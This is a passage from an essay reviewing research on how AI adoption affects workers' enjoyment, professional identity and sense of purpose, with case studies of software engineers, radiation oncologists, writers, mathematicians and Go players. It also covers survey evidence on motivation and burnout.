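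Finally, the ratings describe how people feel about tasks in general, not how they feel after AI has taken over part of one. The study is best read as a reason for concern about which tasks AI will affect, alongside the experiments on what happens when it does.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things at different times.

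| Study | What the AI did | When researchers measured the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Helped with the first of two tasks | On the next task, without AI | Less motivation and more boredom |
| Lee and colleagues (passive use) | Wrote text for people to copy | With AI, then without | More enjoyment, then a reversal |
| Chen and colleagues | Generated pictures | While artists could use AI | Shorter sessions, no data on enjoyment |
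| Hosanagar and Ahn (confirmation group) | Everything except approval | Just after using AI | Less pride than in the other groups |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Contributed ideas and text | Just after using AI | More excitement and less anxiety |

The effect of sharing a task with AI depends largely on which part AI takes. The staff at Procter & Gamble got help with knowledge they lacked, whereas the students who could only approve no longer came up with the idea themselves, as the other groups did. The analyst might be delighted if a model wrote the code for her charts and miserable if it found the cause of the delays, though a survey would count both as "using AI for a report".

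Choice probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments randomly varied whether using AI was voluntary. Given the choice, the analyst would hand over the parts of her work she dislikes. Experiments that tell people to use AI for a whole task also take away the parts they enjoy, so they may exaggerate the harm for people who are free to choose. But many experts have less choice than they appear to. If the analyst's department now allows two days for a report instead of three weeks, she has to let the model do the investigation even if nobody orders her to.

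Most of these experiments took a few hours or a day or two, so they can't show how long the effects last. In such a short time, novelty could make AI look better than it will after a year, while unfamiliarity could make it look worse. They also can't show what happens to someone's skill, or to her pride in it, if she stops practising.

The results for tasks done after using AI could matter most, because even heavy users spend most of their working time without it. People in computer and mathematical occupations use generative AI for about 6 hours of a 40-hour week. If it makes those 6 hours more enjoyable by half a point on a seven-point scale, a fall of just 0.09 points in the other 34 hours would cancel the gain. The fall that Wu and colleagues found was probably several times larger, but they measured it on only one task, straight after the one done with AI. A fall that lasts ten minutes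 would hardly matter, but if it lasts all afternoon, AI could make the week less enjoyable overall, even for someone who always enjoys using it.

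## Professional identity when AI takes over core tasks

The policy analyst could enjoy her new routine and still hesitate when a stranger asks what she does. For twenty years she has answered that she finds out why patients wait so long for treatment. An AI model now does much of that work, so her answer no longer feels quite true.

Professional identity is the part of a person's answer to "who am I?" that rests on their occupation and its skills. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes the beliefs, values, motives and experiences by which people define themselves in a professional role. Identity differs from ownership, which concerns a single result, so the analyst might feel that last month's report was hers yet doubt that she is still an investigator.

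People can lose their professional identity while keeping their status, job security and enjoyment of their work. Suppose a minister still praises an analyst, her post is safe until she retires, and she likes having shorter projects. Her professional identity has still suffered if she no longer sees herself as someone who gets to the bottom of things. By contrast, a surgeon whose hospital closes loses her job, some of her standing and work she loved, but she probably still thinks of herself as a surgeon.

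### What makes a task part of someone's identity

The time a task takes is a poor guide to how much it matters to someone's professional identity. A surgeon may spend more of her week in clinics and meetings than in the operating theatre, but still see herself as someone who operates. Tasks that took years to learn, and that people outside the occupation can't do, probably matter most.

People seem to know which tasks define their professional identity. Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals for *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*. Those in the general sample of 1,000 wanted to keep these tasks and hand over routine ones. One pastor hoped to spend less time on administration and more with people. Someone who takes pride in running an office well might be reluctant to hand over the same work.

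In 2011, the organisational scholar Jennifer Petriglieri set out a widely used account of identity threat. She defined it as an experience that people interpret as a sign of possible harm to an identity's value, its meaning or their ability to act it out. An analyst who no longer investigates anything can't act out her identity. If "analyst" comes to mean someone who checks drafts, the identity's meaning has changed, and if colleagues respect analysts less, the identity has lost value.

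Petriglieri distinguished responses that defend the old identity from responses that change it. The examples here are invented.

| Aim | Response | What the analyst might do |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Run down the source of the threat | Call the model a glorified search engine |
| Defend | Hide the identity | Stop telling people that she is an analyst |
| Defend | Argue for its worth | Show colleagues what the model missed |
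| Change | Care about it less | Put more of herself into her family or her choir |
| Change | Give it a new meaning | Decide that an analyst is someone who gets waiting times down |
| Change | Give it up | Retrain as a teacher |

Defending an identity works best if the threat goes away. An analyst who dismisses this year's AI model will have to dismiss next year's too, and that may be harder. Changing her identity can end the threat, but she may have to give up something she spent twenty years building.

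### Engineers who defended the old identity

Researchers have studied software engineers more than most other experts, and the early interviews show how engineers felt when AI could do only a little of their work. For *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) surveyed 35 engineers and interviewed 11 between June and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The engineers worked at a medium-sized American company whose software monitors other companies' computer systems. The company's lawyers restricted the use of ChatGPT while its managers ran hackathons about it.

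The engineers took pride in writing code. One junior said that engineers can tell who has written their own code and whose skills are progressing. The six juniors, who had less than five years' experience, mostly found AI fast and useful, but several feared that relying on it would stop them from becoming good engineers. Some limited their use of it for that reason.

The five seniors felt little threat to their own skill because they saw few uses for AI in their work. They worried more about control. One said that people should write their own code to understand it and take responsibility for it, and another expected that seniors would have to monitor the advice AI gave juniors. Each group also thought the other was handling AI badly, as juniors saw some seniors as stuck in their ways and seniors suspected juniors of using AI without thinking.

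Juniors and seniors both tended to think that AI threatened somebody else's job. One junior, who described writing scripts as "my entire job", couldn't imagine trusting AI to write them. Another junior worried about the people who would come later. Seniors thought customer support and junior posts were easier to automate than their own jobs.

Schmitt and colleagues argue that these defences helped preserve skills, because juniors who limited their use of AI kept learning. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and interviews from one summer can't show what the engineers knew two years later. The seniors' calm also depended on what AI could do in 2023.

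### Engineers who stopped writing code

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents said they used Claude in an average of 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

Engineers in similar situations reacted differently. One, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" because feeling competent at programming was central to their professional satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited, and had concluded that they only ever enjoyed "what I get out of writing code". A third missed the deep concentration of reworking old code but said they would gladly give it up for the extra productivity.

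The engineer who cares about what the code achieves may have given the identity a new meaning, in Petriglieri's sense, or may have discovered what it had always been based on. The interviews can't show which, because nobody had asked these engineers the same questions before AI arrived. Their answers also weren't anonymous, and people who choose to work at an AI company may mind less than others when AI takes over coding.

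The task has shrunk much further since then. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products in May 2026, and one engineer hadn't written a line for five months. Engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. These figures don't measure how the engineers feel about the change.

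The best recent evidence on how skilled staff feel about AI adoption comes from Denmark. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a 1,200-employee firm that builds software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields. The firm had started promoting AI tools a year earlier but did not require staff to use them. All ten software engineers and one of the three architects described some disruption of their craft identity, but none of the three testers or five senior managers did.

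One engineer said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", and that he was now an engineer who prompts an AI and reads the result. Testers' work had always been finding faults in what other people made, so finding faults in the AI's work was a smaller change. One test manager did feel exposed, but mainly because she thought a tester was easier to fire than an architect, a fear about job security that need not involve doubt about her professional identity.

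The same person can feel both a loss and a gain. One architect complained that AI was taking away the fun parts of his work and had turned him into a "prompt monkey". But he also used it to build prototypes that would once have needed a colleague's time, and said he "suddenly had a developer in [his] back pocket".

These counts call for caution because the groups were tiny, a passing remark counted as much as a crisis, and the interviewers asked directly about concerns. Still, a split of all ten engineers and none of the testers fits the idea that people suffer most when AI takes the task that defines their role. Neither group had rejected AI. The engineer who used to be someone "who writes code" was among the firm's most advanced users, and he started each day by coding by hand to keep the skill.

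By September 2026 journalists were describing the reaction as grief. Bilić Arar (2026), in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, reports that several engineers at one company resigned at the same time. Some hoped the role would return to what it had been, and others left the industry. Her main source is Annie Vella, an engineering leader and researcher who has written that many people became software engineers because they found their identity in building things.

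The article's headline goes further than the research behind it. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI (Bilić Arar gives 77%). Their effort also shifted somewhat from creating code to checking it.

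Some of the engineers found that their experience of the work got worse, even though most felt more productive. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports that 84% described higher productivity in both surveys. But the share who thought AI had worsened their concentration, their mental load or the feedback they got rose from 14% to 27%. These results don't measure identity or grief, and the second survey took place when few engineers used AI agents daily. The claim that engineers are resigning because of their professional identity therefore rests mostly on Vella's conversations with them, which may be accurate but can't show how common such resignations are.

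### Cancer specialists who approve the AI's plans

A doctor may keep making every formal decision while gradually losing the judgement behind it, whereas engineers who stop coding know they have lost a task. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed radiation treatment specialists for the first 12 months in which their five-site North American hospital system routinely used an AI planning tool.

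The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge), 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and ran 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud.

The AI tool proposed how much radiation the tumour and nearby organs would receive, and staff reviewed and adjusted the plan. Planning took 15% less time, the plans improved and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, however, one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them. Some feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

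These doctors kept their titles and still had to sign off on every treatment, but they were losing confidence that the judgement they were signing was their own. If being a doctor means being able to work out what a patient needs, this doubt threatens the meaning of their professional identity, even though an outsider would see no change in the job.

The study can't establish how much skill anyone lost, because it relied largely on what people said and had no comparison group without the tool. Partway through the year, the researchers also responded to the complaints by adding a display of which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why, so the results don't isolate the AI's effect. But the fear of losing skills is reasonable. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists, who examine the gut with a camera, got worse at working without AI after using it.

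### Writers who treat AI as a rival

Some professional writers respond to AI by competing with it. In interviews published in 2025, Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov found writers who relied on skills they thought only humans had and looked for niches that AI couldn't fill. Others welcomed AI and took on the work of managing it.

Anthropic's AI interviewer also questioned 125 creative professionals, about half of them writers. All of them wanted to remain in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated that 60% of the ideas came from the AI.

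*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers to see how such attitudes relate to their working habits. It measured separately how far each writer saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, because the same person can see it as both. It also asked about skill maintenance, which is practice that keeps an existing skill from fading, and job crafting, which is the changes workers make to their own tasks, working relationships or how they think about their role.

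- Writers who mainly saw AI as a rival did more to maintain their skills and to build relationships with other people, but they were less satisfied and under more strain.
- Writers who mainly saw it as a collaborator did more to reorganise their tasks, and they felt more productive and satisfied. Their habits also suggested that their skills would fade faster.
- Writers who strongly held both views reported a lot of job crafting and skill maintenance and high productivity. They were still less satisfied than writers who saw AI only as a collaborator.

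Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether a bit of rivalry with AI keeps writers sharp. Writers who practise a lot may instead see AI as a rival because they are still good enough to compete with it.

A third factor could also lead writers both to see AI as a rival and to practise writing without it. Suppose, in an invented example, that seeing AI as a rival has no effect on practice within either of two professions. Of 100 novelists, 60 see AI as a rival and 70% practise without it. Of 100 advertising copywriters, 20 see it as a rival and 30% practise without it. The 80 writers who see AI as a rival then include 42 novelists and 6 copywriters who practise, or 60%. The other 120 include 28 novelists and 24 copywriters who practise, or 43%. In a survey of all 200, those who see AI as a rival would be much more likely to practise, although the whole difference comes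 from the kind of writing they do.

Researchers can adjust for such differences if they have measured them, but they can't measure everything that might matter, such as how much someone already loved writing. Following the same writers over several years would at least show whether the rivalry or the practice came first. Varanasi and colleagues recommend designing AI tools with more friction to encourage some rivalry. That will help only if rivalry leads to practice. Otherwise, it might just make satisfied writers less satisfied.

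### People who gain

AI can strengthen the professional identity of people who define themselves by results. If the analyst sees herself as someone who gets patients treated sooner, a model that lets her examine six hospitals instead of one makes her feel more like an analyst. Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise and that, on average, 44% of it consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

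Others gain because they can do a wider range of work. One Anthropic engineer, who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude's help that the engineer could not have built alone. When the company's designers, surprised, asked about it, the engineer replied that Claude had done it: "I just prompted it". A wider range of work probably adds little to someone's identity until they count the new work as their own.

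When AI widens the range of work one person can do, it can also threaten someone else. If back-end engineers at Anthropic can build interfaces, the designers there have lost some of what set them apart. A creative director in the AI-led interviews said the product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day no longer got the work.

Optimism also seems to be common among people who hand over a lot of their work. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how the respondents used Claude. Those who delegated the most expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and felt that their skills were growing in value.

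This is hard to reconcile with the idea that handing over tasks always makes a profession less meaningful. But the survey left out people who had stopped using Claude or hardly used it, who are the most likely to feel that it had spoiled their work. As with the writers, the direction of cause is unclear. Delegating may make people optimistic, or people with secure jobs and a flexible idea of their profession may be more willing to delegate. Anthropic also has an interest in favorable results because it sells Claude, although its other studies report plenty of unhappiness.

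### Whether the best performers lose most

Bilić Arar writes that "the best engineers are burning out", and that those who enjoyed writing code by hand are having the hardest time. This may be because the best engineers have usually put the most effort into their craft, and AI may reduce the advantage their skill gave them. Among the illustrators Chen and colleagues studied, for example, earlier performance predicted later performance much less well once they could use AI.

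Enjoying a craft and being good at it are different things, but none of the studies of identity measured how well people performed. Researchers have mostly used experience as a substitute. Mali and colleagues had 48 people, mainly software engineers, rate 26 activities and feelings twice, once for programming with AI and once without it. With AI, they reported less deep focus, less control over the code and less talk with colleagues about technical problems. The differences were larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience than among the other 14.

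That fits the claim only loosely. Of the 14 less experienced people, 12 had spent no more than two years programming without AI, so they had little to compare AI-assisted work with. More than half of the less experienced group were students, whereas most of the experienced group were working engineers. A bigger perceived change also isn't necessarily a bigger loss, since some people are glad to spend less time looking for errors.

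Other results suggest the opposite. In 2023 the juniors felt their competence was under threat and the seniors mostly didn't. One of the Danish engineers who described a disrupted identity had only two years in the industry. Early-career workers in Anthropic's survey were the most concerned about losing their jobs. Bilić Arar herself cites a study of 442 developers that found no significant link between burnout and seniority.

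Experts also tend to get more out of the tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people succeeded more often when they knew more about the subject of their task. But on coding tasks, people from every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. A tax lawyer who builds a tax calculator may therefore find that her expertise now counts for more, while an engineer who was proud of being the only one who could build it may find that his matters less, even if both are among the best in their fields.

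Skill is probably a weaker predictor of who will suffer than how much of a person's identity rests on the task AI takes over. To test the claim about top performers properly, researchers would have to measure performance before AI arrived and then follow the same people, including those who leave. Suppose AI badly hurts 5 of a firm's 10 best engineers and 18 of the other 90. If 4 of those 5 resign and everyone else stays, a later staff survey will show that 1 of the 6 remaining top engineers (17%) and 20% of the rest were badly hurt, and the firm would conclude that its best engineers were coping slightly better than average.

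## Purpose in professions whose hardest goals AI now reaches

An engineer who no longer writes code may still care about what the software does for people. Purpose is the goal beyond oneself that a person believes their work serves. The policy analyst's purpose is to get patients treated sooner, and a medical researcher's might be to cure a disease. Someone can serve a purpose and still be easy to replace. Nursing has a purpose even if a hospital could find new nurses within months.

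A simple argument suggests that AI could nevertheless leave a whole profession without a purpose:

1. A profession exists to produce certain results.
2. AI now produces those results as well as people do, or better.
3. So the profession's human work has lost its purpose.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that work loses its purpose once something else can achieve the same end. People don't normally assume that about each other. A doctor doesn't think her work is pointless because a better doctor practises in the next town, since that doctor can't treat everyone. But hospitals can copy software as often as they like, so a good enough AI system could mean that her work no longer makes a difference to patients. The argument is therefore worth testing, and mathematics is the best field to test it in.

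### What AI proved in 2026

In February 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was "quite safe", because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, quoted him and warned that this could change quickly.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the main events in AI's progress in mathematics. In May, an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a $1 million prize, followed in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

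In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after working with Claude for about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean has confirmed every step, but mathematicians are still writing a guide that would let people follow the argument.

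### What young mathematicians said

Brandenberger and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives more figures from the survey's charts.

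| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% | 9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Chance of a permanent academic job | 76% | 7% |
| Enjoyment of using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

A third of those who answered (86 people) said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they had worked on, while six said they would be "very happy".

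The researchers sent the form to colleagues at other universities, who passed it on through mailing lists and group chats, so unhappy people may have been more likely to fill it in. They describe the survey as "an informal temperature check". The survey also counts a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so morale may have worsened since.

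The percentages don't distinguish a loss of purpose from a fear of unemployment. If three-quarters expect more trouble finding a permanent job, many would doubt their future even while loving mathematics as much as ever. One respondent pointed out that a university could buy a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying a postdoc $40,000 a year, and didn't trust administrators to choose well.

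Some written comments are more clearly about purpose. One person wasn't especially worried about getting a permanent post but wondered what value they would bring to it in five or ten years. Another had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, saw AI immediately find a much shorter one, and now felt that such proofs were meaningless. A third was relaxed, writing, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

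### Whether the goal is theorems or understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for their profession's real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Hairer was among the signatories of the declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Famous problems were useful because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that this process will break down if AI produces correct answers faster than people can absorb them.

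People can learn a lot from a problem they don't solve. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes and looked at the differences between them. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He got nowhere with Fermat, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have.

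*The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) compares the loss of such discoveries to what happened when people stopped going to libraries. Gans remembers that readers who went for one book often found a more useful one beside it on the shelf.

Gowers nevertheless refused to sign. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems, and that the declaration could be read as implying that problem-solvers like him have the wrong temperament. The survey suggests that the medallists' view is more common than his, though far from universal. According to DeepTech, respondents most often said they did mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems in third place.

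A sharper objection is that the profession has not behaved as if understanding were its goal. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, makes this point in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees with the medallists about the goal but says universities have always hired people by counting their papers. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

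David Bessis, a mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, calls this system the theorem economy. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never writing up the proof. He now thinks this was stupid, because once he had claimed the result, nobody else had any incentive to write it up. If the system had rewarded understanding, someone could have earned recognition by explaining the result.

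Most mathematicians seem to be motivated by understanding rather than producing theorems, but the profession has largely paid them for theorems. That may be why the past year has been so hard for young mathematicians, who need theorems to get a job.

### Whether AI can supply the understanding too

If the goal of mathematics is human understanding, AI hasn't reached it by producing a proof that nobody understands. One survey respondent compared such a proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley can't tell why the bridge had to be there.

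Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses* that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also thinks nobody should mourn if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge, and hardly anyone regrets that satellites now do it.

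The respondent with the bridge had already considered part of this. Nobody could re-derive every proof before AI either, but people could usually find someone who had worked through a particular one and ask them. Nobody has yet worked through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

People may be able to ask the AI instead. Some respondents said they understood papers much faster because a model answered their questions immediately, and one found AI at least as helpful as their advisor. But another had become used to letting AI handle difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work through them alone.

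Several senior mathematicians welcome the change for similar reasons. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, says he fears for his job but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, rather than keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. DeepTech reports that Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen. He expects machines to find answers first and people to then work out why they are true and decide what to ask next. He thinks a sense of which problems are worth studying will be the hardest human ability to replace.

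I would be cautious about resting a profession on that ability, since Hairer drew a similar line at new ideas in February.

One respondent now spends less time on details and more on the big picture, but expected AI to surpass them at that too within a year or so.

The medallists' answer also protects mathematics more than it protects professional mathematicians. Understanding has to happen in a person, but if AI can explain a proof to anyone who is curious, that person needn't be a professional. Mathematicians use the term "proof digestion" for the work of helping their community understand a proof after it has been checked, such as giving talks and writing surveys. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents would rather leave the field than do mainly this work. One respondent doubted that anyone would fund it on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mostly from people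 who already had permanent jobs.

### Who counts as the author of a proof

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get credit for a proof that AI found. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

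The disagreement is partly about what an author's name is for. If a paper lists a human author, readers know who will answer for mistakes, but they may wrongly assume that this person had the idea. If it lists Claude, they know where the idea came from, but Claude can't take responsibility or apply for a job. If it lists a company, they can't tell how much its staff contributed. One survey respondent thought humans deserved the credit because models learn from human research and people choose the questions and check the answers. That may be fair to mathematicians as a group, but it doesn't help a hiring committee choose between two of them.

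Getting credit for work doesn't guarantee pride in it either. Another respondent, who had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs AI had discovered, said the papers were good for a CV but nothing to be proud of.

More detailed disclosure would settle some of this. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require it. He begins by listing how he used AI for the essay itself, which included fact-checking and compiling the bibliography but none of the writing. Quanta reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

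STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their results. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining it. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions, and in November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

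Some academics want similar tests in hiring. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a group of theory faculty advising committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to find out how well the candidate understands them. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch recommend giving more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations. They also want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", which prizes being the first to prove something.

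An oral examination is probably the better test, because an author can read out an AI-written explanation but will struggle with follow-up questions. Either way, such rules bring the profession's rewards closer to the purpose the medallists say it has. But they only affect who gets the existing jobs and can't make anyone fund more.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had ten years to get used to losing to AI, so Go is a useful comparison for mathematics even though the two differ. According to DeepTech, the German Mathematical Society objects that mathematics, unlike a board game, isn't a closed system that a machine can exhaust by training.

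Danaher and Nyholm introduced the achievement gap with the example of the Go player Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019. In the 2024 New York Times article *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, he said that he could no longer enjoy the game and felt that people had lost much of their awe at creativity and originality. He was 36 when he retired, an age at which many players are past their best, so he might not have continued for long anyway.

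Other Go professionals kept playing and improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used an AI program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after AI surpassed people. Players also made more new moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found larger improvements among younger players.

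These studies cover only people who kept playing, so they can't show how many lost heart as Lee did. Chess has a longer history with machines, and participation has clearly survived superhuman programs. In December 2022, 25 years after the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, Chess.com announced that it had reached 100 million members. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and the pandemic brought in a lot of new players.

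A game can keep its purpose because human effort is part of the result people want. Two Go players want to find out which of them will win, and they have to play each other to learn that, even if a program could beat them both. Spectators also mostly pay to watch people. But Lee seems to have wanted to be the best there was at Go and to create something original, and AI could take that away.

Patients waiting for an operation want it soon, and few care whether an analyst or an AI model found the cause of the delay. Shortening waits is as valuable a purpose as ever, and an analyst who cares about patients should be glad that AI can help them. But that purpose no longer gives her a reason to investigate the delay herself. The argument at the start of this section is therefore much stronger for a service to others than for a game.

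People can go on exploring mathematics for pleasure, as they play chess, even if machines are better at it. But governments and universities, rather than spectators, pay mathematicians' salaries, partly because they want the results and the teaching. Mathematicians' jobs are therefore less secure than mathematics as a pastime.

### How many people work for more than money

Few people play Go or prove theorems for a living. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they rated most important in a job, and asked whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of their current salary in steps of ten percentage points.

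| Main reason for working | Share of workers | Median offer needed to quit | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 90% of salary | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 79% would turn to leisure or travel |
| Community at work | 23% | 80% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 55% would seek other work or start a business |

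About three-quarters of workers would leave for their full salary or less, but 20% refused even 120% of it. The share who refused varied little with income, at 21% among people on low incomes, 18% in the middle and 22% at the top. It was slightly higher among white-collar workers (21%) than among blue-collar workers (17%). In India it was 29%, but the online sample there was mostly graduates with white-collar jobs.

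Purpose or learning was the main motivation for 38% of professionals, compared with 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. After Jacobs adjusted for other differences, people with a degree were about six percentage points more likely to be motivated mainly by purpose or learning.

The shares depend partly on how he handled ties. About a third of the workers he classified gave two or three reasons the same top score, and he assigned them to whichever of those reasons fewer people rated that highly. So someone who rated both pay and purpose "very important" counted as working for purpose. He reports that his results were consistent without this rule, but the table probably understates how many people care about money as much as purpose.

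In Jacobs's model, the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to leave is

salary + non-financial value of the job − non-financial value of life without it

If a woman who earns $50,000 would quit in return for $40,000, then, pay aside, she must value life without the job $10,000 more than life with it. By this measure, most people who work for purpose would still rather not have their jobs. But they wouldn't necessarily give up the purpose, since most would volunteer or care for others. A mathematician with a guaranteed income could likewise keep doing mathematics.

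People who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave their jobs. For each standard deviation of perceived threat, the income they required fell by 3.4 percentage points of salary among those who worked for purpose or learning and by 2.1 points among those who worked for pay. Jacobs's formula gives this result if the prospect of replacement lowers the non-financial value of the job. But Jacobs warns that the direction of causation is unclear, and pessimists may both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less. Someone who expects to be out of work in five years also has a purely financial reason to accept a guaranteed income now.

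## Engagement, burnout and resignations across the workforce

The guaranteed income in Jacobs's survey was hypothetical, so most of the workers are still in their jobs. Their employers will want to know whether AI has made them less engaged, burned them out or led them to look for other work. An afternoon-long experiment or interviews with twenty engineers can't answer that. Large surveys get closer, though a lot depends on the questions they ask.

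### What the surveys ask

Job satisfaction is a fairly calm judgement that one's job is a good one. Engagement is energy, dedication and absorption in the job. Intrinsic motivation is narrower than either because it concerns particular tasks, not the whole job. A policy analyst may be engaged because she wants patients treated sooner, even if she enjoys few of her tasks.

Burnout happens when long exposure to stress gradually uses up someone's psychological reserves. *Human-computer interaction* lists the usual three components: emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (a cold detachment from patients, clients or colleagues) and a reduced sense of accomplishment.

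| Measure | A typical item |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with your current job?" |
| Engagement | "At my job, I feel strong and vigorous" |
| Intrinsic motivation | "I enjoyed doing this activity very much" |
| Burnout | "Do you feel worn out at the end of the working day?" |

The satisfaction and engagement items come from a Finnish survey described below. The other two come from standard questionnaires, the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory and the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory.

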